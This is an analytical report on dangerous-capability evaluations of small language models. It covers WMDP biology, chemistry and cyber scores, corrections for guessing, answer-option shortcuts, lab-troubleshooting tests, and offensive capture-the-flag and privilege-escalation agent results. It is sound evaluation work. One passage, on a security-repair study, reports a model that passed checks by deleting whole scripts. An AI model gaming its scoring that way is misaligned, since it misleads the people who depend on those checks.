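An extremely compressed model may still retain many facts if the original is large enough. PrismML's 27-billion-parameter model takes up 3.9 GB, or about 31 billion bits. That is five times the space of a 3-billion-parameter model at 2 bits, though too little to hold the 54 billion bits of facts that a 27-billion-parameter model could store at 16 bits. If its developers used that space well, it could contain far more specialist knowledge than the models that phones usually run.

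## Recognition and free recall in tests of hazardous knowledge

Gemma 3 4B correctly answered only 7% of the tier 4 questions in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, but it scored about 64% on a widely used test of dual-use biology. One reason may be the subject, since widely taught biology is easier to retain than the founding year of a state park. Another is that the tier questions require free recall, while the biology test is multiple choice, so a model only has to recognize the right answer and would score 25% by guessing at random.

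The biology test is part of WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) explains how it was built and how to read its scores.

### What WMDP asks

WMDP has 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity, each with four options. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question. The writers started from threat models, which describe the steps someone would take to cause harm, and asked what that person would need to know. The cyber questions, for example, follow an attack from when the attacker gathers information about the target to what they do after getting in.

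A public test can't include the most hazardous knowledge without spreading it, so the team asked about its precursors, neighbours and components instead. Similarly, one could test whether a model knows a secret bread recipe by asking how yeast ferments, how bakers make similar breads and how hot the oven should be.

Experts also removed questions they considered too sensitive, including 122 on biology, which the team used to check the rest. Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored about the same on the removed questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team trained it to suppress hazardous knowledge. The public questions therefore seem to be a reasonable substitute for more dangerous ones, though the evidence comes from a single model.

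Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. They also warn that many biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, so a model may have memorized an answer without understanding it.

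Some of the cyber questions require the model to interpret source code or the contents of a file, so a cyber score reflects procedural skill as well as factual knowledge stored in the model's weights.

### Scoring by letter

The standard scoring program shows the model a question, four options labelled A to D, and the word "Answer:". It then compares the probabilities the model gives the four letters as the next token, and records the most probable one as the answer. If a model gave A 12%, B 9%, C 4% and D 3%, with most of the rest on words that would begin a refusal (these numbers are invented), the program would still record A.

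When a model is scored on the probabilities it assigns to the answer letters, it can't lose points just by declining to answer. This method suits phone-sized models well because their refusals are unreliable. Training a model to avoid a subject may still affect its score by changing those probabilities.

Letter scoring also requires the model to connect each letter with the text of its option. If a very small or partly trained model does this badly, as the student model of He and colleagues probably did on MMLU, a low WMDP score doesn't show that it lacks the knowledge.

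O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format was lowering their models' scores. They had pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on text without dual-use biology. They then trained two of the models, one that had seen dual-use biology and one that hadn't, on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents from other subjects. Both models' scores on a subset of the WMDP biology questions rose by only about 2 points, so unfamiliarity with the format wasn't holding either model back. The same check would work for any small model with a suspiciously low score.

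### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. Its accuracy a will be

a = k + (1 − k) / 4,

which rearranges to

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75.

The correction lowers a score of 55% to 40% and a score of 85% to 80%. Based on the raw scores, the better model appears to know about one and a half times as much as the other, but based on the corrected scores it appears to know twice as much.

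Scores close to 25% need careful interpretation. A model that guessed every answer to the 408 chemistry questions would score between about 21% and 29% in 19 out of 20 attempts. The correction for guessing turns 29% into 5%, so a corrected score of 5% could be due to luck alone.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. In practice, a model can often rule out some options. If it never knew the answer but could always eliminate two wrong options, it would score 50%, which the formula converts to 33%.

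Partial knowledge can also lower a score. Suppose the options for the invented yeast strain that grows best at 27°C are 24, 27, 30 and 33°C. A model that has learned only that most strains grow best at 30°C will pick 30 and do worse than one that guesses at random. On a test with many tempting wrong answers like this, the formula underestimates what a model has learned.

A study of news questions suggests that models can often pick the correct option without knowing the answer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from same-day BBC reports. Each question had five options, with wrong answers meant to be hard to eliminate. Without web search, accuracy was still between 51% and 61%, even though the reports appeared after the models' training data ended. Correcting for guessing among five options,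 (a − 0.2) / 0.8 where a is accuracy, gives 39% to 51%. Some questions asked about older background facts that a model could have learned, but the models probably got many answers right by choosing the option that sounded most plausible.

### Clues in the answer options

O'Brien and colleagues found that someone who knew no biology could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always choosing the longest option. After the correction for guessing, that person would appear to know 28% of the answers. Right answers probably tend to be longer because the writers added qualifications to make them strictly true. A model can learn this pattern from the many exams in its training text.

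To find out which questions contained such clues, the team gave three large models the answer options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked the right option 55% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51% and OLMo 2 32B 50%. Memorization can't explain Llama 3.3's result, because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. Correcting for guessing lowers Llama 3.3's score from 55% to 40%.

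Without seeing the questions, all three models chose the correct answer on 405 of the 1,273. Independent guessing would have produced only about 20 such cases. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405, leaving a shortcut-resistant subset of 868 questions. On those, the three models' accuracy without the questions works out at about 30% on average, close to chance. Other models may be able to use clues that these three did not.

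The shortcut-resistant subset also leaves out some questions that do test knowledge. Many answer options are complete statements about biology, and a model with knowledge of the subject can sometimes pick the true one without seeing the question. Part of the drop in scores on the subset may therefore come from removing questions that the models could answer from knowledge.

### Filling in the blank

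O'Brien and colleagues also made a fill-in-the-blank version, in which the model never sees the options together. The scoring program puts each of the four answers after the question in turn and measures how probable the model finds it:

score = (1/T) · Σ log p(token t | question and earlier tokens), summed over the T tokens of the answer.

The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Dividing by T keeps the score from favoring short answers merely because they have fewer tokens. If a model gives each token of a two-token answer a probability of 30% and each token of a ten-token answer 60%, the short answer is more probable as a whole. The long answer still scores higher, because its average log probability per token is −0.51, compared with −1.20 for the short one.

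This format can't handle questions that depend on seeing all the options, such as those with "Both A and C" as an answer. The team used OpenAI's o3 model to find and remove 197 such questions, leaving 1,076. The next table compares the formats for six models below 10 billion parameters. The last two columns are corrected for guessing.

| Model | All questions, by letter | Shortcut-resistant, by letter | Fill-in-the-blank | All questions, corrected | Fill-in-the-blank, corrected |
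|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% | 48% | 15% |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 63.9% | 53.7% | 38.1% | 52% | 17% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% | 56% | 24% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 66.4% | 56.5% | 45.4% | 55% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% | 63% | 28% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% | 59% | 33% |

Every model scored 20 to 26 points lower on the fill-in-the-blank questions than on the full test. After the correction, the two Gemma models lost about two-thirds of their apparent knowledge, while the larger models lost 44% to 58%. The comparison is slightly uneven because the full test includes 197 questions that the fill-in-the-blank version leaves out.

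Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu-3 8B come from the same pretrained model, so they probably store nearly the same facts. But Tulu scored 3 points lower than Llama when answering by letter and 3.5 points higher on the fill-in-the-blank questions. So a gap of a few points between two models in one format is weak evidence that one knows more than the other.

The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dual-use biology scored 40% to 41% on the full test but only around chance on the fill-in-the-blank version. A model that has learned very few of the relevant facts can evidently appear to know about a fifth of the answers, even after correcting for guessing, when it answers by choosing a letter.

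Even the fill-in-the-blank version doesn't measure free recall, because the right answer is still one of four candidates. For the invented yeast strain, a model might give the right answer, 27°C, a probability of 2% and give 30°C most of the rest. If the four candidates were 21, 24, 27 and 36, it could easily choose 27 and get full credit, but with no candidates it would output 30.

Scores in this format can also underestimate a model's knowledge. A model that has retained a fact may still assign a low probability to the test writer's wording of it, especially if the answer is a long phrase. Free answers avoid this problem if the grader accepts any wording with the right meaning.

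### The same questions with free answers

Suzgun and colleagues compared chatbots' multiple-choice and free answers to questions about one day's news, 6 April 2026. Across 850 pairs of answers, the chatbots scored 86.9% with options and 70% to 71% without them. Three language models graded the free answers, and all three agreed on 95% of them.

Lucky guesses explain only a small part of that drop. Correcting the multiple-choice score for guessing lowers it to 84%, which leaves a gap of about 13 points. The options must have helped in other ways, for instance by cueing a detail or showing how precise the answer had to be.

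The drop was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model. Weaker models guess more often, so some of this difference is expected. Based on the models' scores in the main study, guessing alone would make GPT-4o-mini's drop about 6 points larger than Gemini 3 Pro's. The actual difference was 11 points, although Gemini 3 Pro answered only 100 of the 150 questions.

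The chatbots had web search for this comparison, so it shows the effect of the format but provides little evidence about stored knowledge. The gap could be larger or smaller for a phone-sized model answering from its weights.

Answer options don't always help. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models the same questions with and without options. Four of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, including SmolLM2-1.7B and Qwen2.5-3B. On average, the models did better with options on questions about whom a pronoun refers to, but worse with them on short factual questions chosen to elicit false answers. One likely reason is that the options included popular misconceptions that a model might not have produced on its own.

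These averages don't show how each phone-sized model did, and neither set of questions tests specialist knowledge. For a rare technical detail, free recall should nearly always be harder than recognition, because the model has to produce an exact name or number. The Gemma models' fill-in-the-blank scores are more direct evidence for dual-use biology, but they probably still overstate how often those models could supply such a detail unaided.

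Rahmani and colleagues also asked the models to review their own answers up to five times. Free-recall answers improved in the first round or two, then levelled off or got worse as the models replaced some right answers with wrong ones. Asking a model again is therefore an unreliable way to get a fact it doesn't readily recall.

### Users who bring their own candidates

Free recall may be too strict a test of how useful a model is. Someone whose yeast culture has failed might already suspect the temperature, the sugar, contamination or old stock, and only want to know which is most likely. A model that couldn't list these causes might still pick the right one. For this person, a multiple-choice score measures the model's usefulness more fairly than a free-recall score.

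A model that recognizes right answers can help a user choose from a list only if the right answer is on it. On WMDP it always is, because experts wrote the options. Suppose a user's list of four includes the right answer half the time, and the model then picks it 54% of the time, as Gemma 3 4B Instruct did on the shortcut-resistant questions. The user would get the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% for picking at random. Someone who knows enough to write a good list would probably do better than random without the model, so the real benefit would be smaller. A beginner's list would include the right answer less often. Recognition is therefore most useful to people who already know the field fairly well.

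Users may also present a wrong candidate answer as fact. When Suzgun and colleagues put subtle false premises into their questions, chatbots' scores fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. The most easily misled chatbot accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. These chatbots could search the web, so a phone-sized model relying on its weights would probably be no better at catching the error.

A user could find candidate answers in a document or through a search, but the source may also give the correct answer. O'Brien and colleagues found that even their models trained without dual-use biology did well on questions about it when the prompt included a paper's abstract that gave the answer. Answering from an abstract depends on the model's ability to read, and hardly at all on facts in its weights.

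## Biological knowledge scores across model sizes

On WMDP's biology questions, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scores 66%, and Llama 3.1 405B, which is more than 100 times larger, scores 85%. On Li's test of obscure facts, models of these sizes should score about 32% and 66%, a gap nearly twice as wide. Some of the small model's success on WMDP comes from biology it has retained, and the rest comes from the multiple-choice format. The larger models score close together because few of the questions are hard enough to separate them.

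### WMDP biology scores from 0.5 to 480 billion parameters

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of model sizes, using the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they scored answers by letter. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) adds four larger open models. Meta had these models write out their answers, which let some reason first.

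The table gives total parameters, not the number active at once.

| Parameters | Model | Released | Score | Corrected for guessing | Scored by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2024 | 51% | 35% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| 1 billion | Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | 57% | 43% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2024 | 67% | 56% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
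| 3 billion | Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 66% | 55% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| 4 billion | Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 2025 | 64% | 52% | Letter | O'Brien and colleagues |
| 7 billion | OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 2024 | 66% | 55% | Letter | O'Brien and colleagues |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 75% | 67% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| 8 billion | Tulu 3 8B | 2024 | 70% | 59% | Letter | O'Brien and colleagues |
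| 8 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 73% | 64% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| 32 billion | Code World Model | 2025 | 78% | 71% | Written answer | Meta |
| 32 billion | Qwen2.5 32B | 2024 | 81% | 75% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| 70 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 83% | 77% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| 72 billion | Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 84% | 79% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
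| 120 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 86% | 82% | Written answer | Meta |
| 400 billion | Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 86% | 82% | Written answer | Meta |
| 405 billion | Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 85% | 80% | Letter | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| 480 billion | Qwen3-Coder | 2025 | 83% | 78% | Written answer | Meta |

Small differences between scores from different sources mean little. Dombrowski's and O'Brien's teams agree to within a point on Llama 3.1 8B, but *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports 69.8% for that model and 62.3% for Llama 3.2 3B, both 3 to 4 points lower than in the table.

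Scores depend on training as well as size. Qwen2.5 1.5B slightly outscores Llama 3.2 3B, which has twice as many parameters. Code World Model and Qwen3-Coder, both built for programming, score no higher than general-purpose models a fraction of Qwen3-Coder's size.

### Points gained per tenfold increase in size

To compare different parts of the range, divide the difference between two scores by the number of tenfold steps between the model sizes:

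gain = (a₂ − a₁) / log₁₀(P₂ / P₁),

where a is accuracy and P is the number of parameters. Llama gains 16 points between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, which is 0.9 of a tenfold step, so the rate is 17.7 points per tenfold increase.

| Family | Range | Raw gain per tenfold increase | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 to 8 billion | 17.7 points | 23.6 points |
| Llama | 8 to 70 billion | 10.6 points | 14.2 points |
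| Llama | 70 to 405 billion | 2.6 points | 3.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 to 7 billion | 20.9 points | 27.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 to 72 billion | 8.9 points | 11.9 points |

The correction for guessing multiplies every difference by four-thirds, which makes the curve steeper but doesn't move the point where it flattens, at around 70 billion parameters. The larger models in the table all score between 83% and 86%, and Meta's margin of error is about 2 points either way.

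WMDP scores probably flatten because the test contains few questions that only the largest models can answer. Some of the questions that these models all miss may also be ambiguous or have the wrong answer marked as correct, as happens in most large tests. Models do keep learning more facts as they grow, since scores on Li's obscure questions kept rising along a straight line up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The flattening therefore makes phone-sized models look closer to the largest models than they are.

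### Chemistry

WMDP's chemistry questions separate the sizes more clearly. The next table compares the two subjects for the Llama family, using scores corrected for guessing.

| Subject | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 43% | 55% | 64% | 77% | 80% |
| Chemistry | 20% | 28% | 37% | 56% | 64% |

By this measure, the 3-billion-parameter model has 68% of the largest model's knowledge in biology but only 44% in chemistry. Llama's raw chemistry scores rise from 40% to 73%, with about the same gain per tenfold increase in parameters from 8 to 70 billion as from 1 to 8 billion. Qwen2.5 rises from 37% at 0.5 billion parameters to 64% at 72 billion. Among the models Meta tested, Llama 4 Maverick scored 76.5%, gpt-oss-120b 73.3%, Qwen3-Coder 65.9% and Code World Model 64.6%.

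It isn't clear why small models do so much worse in chemistry. The questions may cover rarer facts, require more calculation or contain fewer clues in the answer options. O'Brien and colleagues looked for such clues only in the biology questions. There are fewer chemistry questions, so the chemistry scores are also less precise, with a margin of error of 4 to 5 points.

### Newer small models

Gemma 3 4B, from 2025, scored about 2 points lower in biology than Llama 3.2 3B, from 2024. Models with 32 billion parameters showed no clear progress either. Qwen3 32B, also from 2025, scored 81.5% in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, and its predecessor scored 81% in the main table. The actual gain may be a few points, because the same paper's scores for the two Llama models were lower than those of Dombrowski and colleagues.

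Scores improved somewhat among earlier models. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Zephyr-7B, from 2023, scored 64.5% and the slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 69.8%. These are too few models to establish a trend, but their scores are consistent with Li's finding that factual scores at a given size have barely risen. Gemma 3 4B is a generation older than the Gemma 4 models behind Android's Gemini Nano 4. If the pattern holds, the Gemma 4 models should also score in the 60s.

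### Why a 1-billion-parameter model scores 57%

Much of that score requires no specialist knowledge, since even the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained without dual-use biology got about 40%. If that is a fairer floor than 25%, the share of answers a model knows becomes

k = (a − 0.4) / 0.6.

This gives 28% for Llama 3.2 1B, 43% for the 3-billion-parameter version and 75% for the largest. These figures are rough because the floor comes from a single family of models and a 1-billion-parameter model may be worse at eliminating options.

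The questions with clues in their answer options also narrow the score gap between models. O'Brien and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B Instruct scored 85.7% and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 89.1% on the 405 questions that three large models could answer from the options alone, a gap of 3.5 points. The gap was 10.9 points on the other 868 questions. The 405 questions make up about a third of the test but account for 43% of the Gemma model's correct answers.

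Even so, small models retain some of the biology. One of the test's six topics is research on viral vectors, viruses that scientists modify to carry genes into cells. Many gene therapies depend on them, so textbooks and ordinary medical papers often explain the basics.

Skill at exams may explain part of the difference between model families. Qwen2.5-7B scored 14 points lower than Llama 3 8B on Wang and colleagues' test of factual recall, but 2 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP biology. Qwen2.5 may have seen more science in training, or it may be better at picking a plausible option. In either case, a model's WMDP score is a poor guide to how much it knows about other subjects.

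### Whether the gap widens on rarer facts

*LABEL* (2026) describes an experiment on medicines in which the difference between small and large models didn't keep growing as facts got rarer. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with five-choice questions on three kinds of fact: the diseases a drug is approved to treat, its unapproved uses, and its contraindications (conditions in which patients shouldn't take it).

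| Kind of fact | 0.5 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | 31.5% | 49.8% |
| Unapproved uses | 28.5% | 35.8% |
| Contraindications | 22% to 27% at every size | 22% to 27% at every size |

Random guessing would score 20%, so even the largest of these models knew very few contraindications. Wikipedia mentions only 40 of the 600 contraindications in the test, compared with 101 of the 600 approved uses. Across the three kinds of fact, the largest model scored 17.5 to 26.7 points higher than the smallest on facts that Wikipedia mentions, but only 4.1 to 16.6 points higher on the others.

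A larger model can outscore a smaller one only on facts that it has learned. In Li's tiers, Llama 3.2 3B and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 are 4 points apart on the easiest questions, 87 points apart in tier 4 and only 16 apart in tier 6, where both do badly. The gap is widest on facts of intermediate rarity, which only the larger model has learned. The largest model in the *LABEL* experiment has 14 billion parameters, and a much larger one might have scored far above the small models on contraindications too.

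As topics get rarer, the ratio between two models' scores can keep growing even after the gap in points narrows. Smith and colleagues' formula for academic references gives a 405-billion-parameter model about 5 times the score of a 3-billion-parameter model on a topic with a million works, and about 12 times on a topic with a thousand. Someone who needs one rare detail would probably care more about the ratio than the gap, because a small model that is right 4% of the time is of little use.

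WMDP biology seems to consist mostly of material at the easy end of this range, which would explain both why small models score high and why scores level off among larger models.

### Tests of laboratory troubleshooting

The questions in harder biology tests are about what went wrong in an experiment or how to carry out a procedure. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, helped develop three of these tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work, the Virology Capabilities Test covers work with viruses, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that worry biosecurity experts.

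In the version that developers use most, each question lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the correct ones and no others. Four statements allow 15 possible non-empty selections, so a random guess succeeds 7% of the time, falling to 0.1% with ten statements.

This scoring also magnifies small differences in knowledge. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a question with n statements right with probability pⁿ. On six-statement questions, a model that judges 90% of statements correctly gets 53% of the questions right. At 80% it gets 26%, and at 70% it gets 12%. A phone-sized model that knows slightly less about each statement could therefore score far lower on the test.

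Meta gave the four models from its WMDP comparison the text-only parts of these tests, plus two tests of laboratory protocols. In BioLP-Bench, the model gets no answer options and has to find the mistake that would make a protocol fail while ignoring harmless changes. Meta's own BioProtocol Proxy has 400 multiple-choice questions about organisms chosen as low-risk stand-ins for dangerous ones. In some questions, the model has to identify a missing step.

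| Test | Code World Model (32B) | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | Qwen3-Coder (480B) | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1% | 86.3% | 86.4% | 83.2% | – |
| Molecular Biology | 32.7% | 47.4% | 41.8% | 38.5% | 33% |
| Human Pathogen | 31.2% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 33.2% | 31% |
| Virology | 23.8% | 40.7% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 22% |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% | 12.5% | – |
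| BioProtocol Proxy | 43.6% | 50.3% | 46.0% | 51.0% | – |

Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b tie on WMDP, but gpt-oss-120b leads by 13 points in virology and 9 on BioLP-Bench. Size can't explain those leads, since Maverick is more than three times larger. gpt-oss-120b reasons at length before answering and Maverick doesn't, which probably explains much of the difference. Qwen3-Coder is 15 times the size of Code World Model but beats it by only 2 points in virology and trails it on BioLP-Bench. The margins of error on the three SecureBio tests are 6 to 9 points, but size clearly predicts scores less well on these tests than on WMDP.

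Large open models have improved on these tests since then. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open models, including the company's own 501-billion-parameter Beam. The best virology score was 56.4%, on a newer version of the test on which human experts averaged 21.1%. Every model scored at least 48% on the Human Pathogen test and 43% on the Molecular Biology test. The company also used World-Class Biology, which has 96 free-response research questions and on which PhD-level biologists average less than 14%. Kimi K3 scored 47.9% and Beam 37.9%.

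A model can beat experts on a written test without being a better guide in the laboratory. The experts answered many of these questions without the breadth of text that a large model is trained on, and Reflection AI itself cautions that the tests don't measure whether the model improves anyone's experimental work. Measuring that requires trials with human participants.

### What is missing for phone-sized models

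Neither Meta nor Reflection AI ran the harder tests on the small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that have WMDP scores. The smallest model in Meta's comparison is about ten times the size of a phone-sized one. We therefore can't compare how laboratory troubleshooting and WMDP scores change with model size, and the four models Meta tested are too different to extrapolate troubleshooting scores to smaller sizes.

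Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed developers' safety reports on small models in 2025 and found little useful information. Meta said that it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical and biological risks, but didn't publish the methods or results. Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5 contained only a brief safety evaluation, which measured the models' willingness to answer requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, not their knowledge.

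A phone-sized model without step-by-step reasoning would probably score below Code World Model's 24% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and perhaps not far above the few per cent expected from guessing. A small model that reasons well could do better, since gpt-oss-120b far outscored Maverick on the same questions.

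## Cyber knowledge and offensive performance under ten billion parameters

A cyber test can require a model to answer questions, work on a single piece of code or text, or use tools to reach a goal that takes many steps. Small general-purpose models usually do worst on the multi-step tasks, but they may also improve the most on them with training. Training on practice exercises raised one 4-billion-parameter model's score from 41% to 93% on a set of multi-step tasks that a leading commercial model solved every time.

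### WMDP's cyber questions

Dombrowski and colleagues gave WMDP's cyber questions to the same Llama and Qwen2.5 models that they tested on biology.

| Model | Parameters | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 34% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 36% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 41% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 40% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 53% | 37% |
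| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 61% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 63% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 62% | 49% |

Small models fall further behind large ones in cyber than in biology. After correcting for chance, Llama 3.2 3B scores about 40% as high as the largest Llama model in cyber, compared with 68% in biology. Llama's raw cyber score rises by about 11 points per tenfold increase in parameters from 1 to 70 billion, and by 8 points per tenfold increase from 70 to 405 billion, where the biology score barely improves.

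The smallest models may contain even less cyber knowledge than their corrected scores indicate. In biology, models trained without the relevant material still scored about 40% by using clues in the answer options. If the cyber options contain similar clues, a score of 36% could reflect almost no knowledge.

Coding skill also affects these scores, particularly on questions about how attackers look for flaws, the stage Li and colleagues emphasized most. This could explain why Qwen2.5-7B scores 7 points higher than Llama 3.1 8B.

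### Small models trained on security text

Further training on security material can bring a small model close to much larger ones on some question sets. Foundation-Sec-8B is a security-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. Its developers' *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) reports results on CTIBench, which tests threat intelligence (the analysis of known attackers and software flaws).

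On CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, Foundation-Sec-8B came within 2 points of Llama 3.1 70B and within 1 point of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. In another CTIBench task, the model reads a description of a software flaw and must name the standard category of weakness behind it. On that task, Foundation-Sec-8B beat Llama 3.1 70B by about 1 point and GPT-4o-mini by 6. The security training had added only a little over 3 points, so the original 8-billion-parameter model can't have been far behind.

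*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports larger gains for CyberPal 2.0, a family of security-trained models with 4 to 20 billion parameters that beat their base models by 7% to 14% on average. The 4-billion-parameter version outscored DeepSeek-V3, a far larger general model, on multiple-choice questions about threat intelligence. It also beat most of the leading models in the comparison at matching flaws to categories.

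Both sets of results come from the models' own developers. The second task suits small models well because the question gives the details of the flaw and the answer comes from a published list of categories. A model can do well by learning the list and how analysts apply it, without having memorized any obscure flaw.

### Single-step tasks

*DefenderBench* (2025) tests models on security questions, single-step tasks and simulated networks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 88% at recognizing one kind of malicious content but only 24% and 17% in the two simulated networks. Its overall score was 54.7, compared with 68.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version and 78.4 for the reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

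Small models do much worse on problems that need exact working. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács, 2025) tested models on 50 puzzles that each hide a short text behind weak cryptography. A model had eight attempts at each puzzle and got credit if any succeeded.

| Model | No tools | Able to run Python code |
|---|---|---|
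| Llama 3.1 8B | 2% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 34% |
| o3 | 32% | 92% |

OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, gained far more from the tool than the others did. Part of its gain may come from a longer output limit, because the shorter limit in the no-tools test often cut off its reasoning. The gap between 92% and 10% is still very large, and a knowledge test wouldn't reveal it.

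Repairing flawed code is a more defensive single-step task. *Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B to find and fix flaws in scripts. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and training strengthens whatever scored well, improved the repairs substantially. But it seemed to work only after the model had learned the basics from examples. When the scoring lacked certain checks, the model sometimes removed flaws by deleting most or all of a script.

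### Capture-the-flag exercises

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player solves a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on three collections of exercises. InterCode-CTF has 91 usable exercises at high-school level, NYU CTF has 192 at university level, and Cybench has 40 from professional competitions. The models had a Linux command line and up to 40 turns per exercise. The team ran each exercise three times and reported the success rate of a single attempt.

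| Model | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.1% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| CTF-Dojo-8B (security-trained) | 53.8% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Cyber-Zero-8B (security-trained) | 64.8% | 6.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder (480B) | 70.3% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.5% | 6.2% | 27.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.8% | 18.2% | 30.0% |

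The two security-trained models are versions of Qwen3-8B trained on records of solved exercises. Cyber-Zero-8B averaged 23.2% over all 323 exercises, close to the 24.5% of Qwen3-Coder, which is 60 times larger. Both scores are low in absolute terms, as each model solved about two-thirds of the school exercises and few of the rest. A score of 10% on Cybench represents four exercises, so small differences there mean little.

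A score also depends on the number of attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving an exercise each time and its attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, ten attempts give it a 40% chance of solving it at least once. But a model that always solves the same two exercises out of 40 also averages 5%, and extra attempts won't help it. Qwen3-Coder solved 25% of the Cybench exercises when Meta allowed ten attempts, compared with 10% when Zhuo and colleagues allowed one. The two teams' set-ups probably differed in other ways too. Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, solved only 17.5% in Meta's test.

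All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading ones have improved greatly since then.

### Reinforcement learning on practice exercises

*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result for a phone-sized model. The models were tested on 12 practice Linux machines, each with a deliberate weakness. The model starts with an ordinary user account and has 20 rounds to gain administrator rights. It can run commands and check passwords it finds. Each round consists of one response from the model and the results of its commands. Every model attempted each machine 10 times.

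PrivEsc-LLM 4B is a version of Qwen3 4B trained first on a larger model's successful runs and then with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Success within 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, best setting | 30.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.8% |
| Qwen3 14B, with reasoning | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, after training on examples | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% |
| PrivEsc-LLM 4B | 93.3% |
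| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% |

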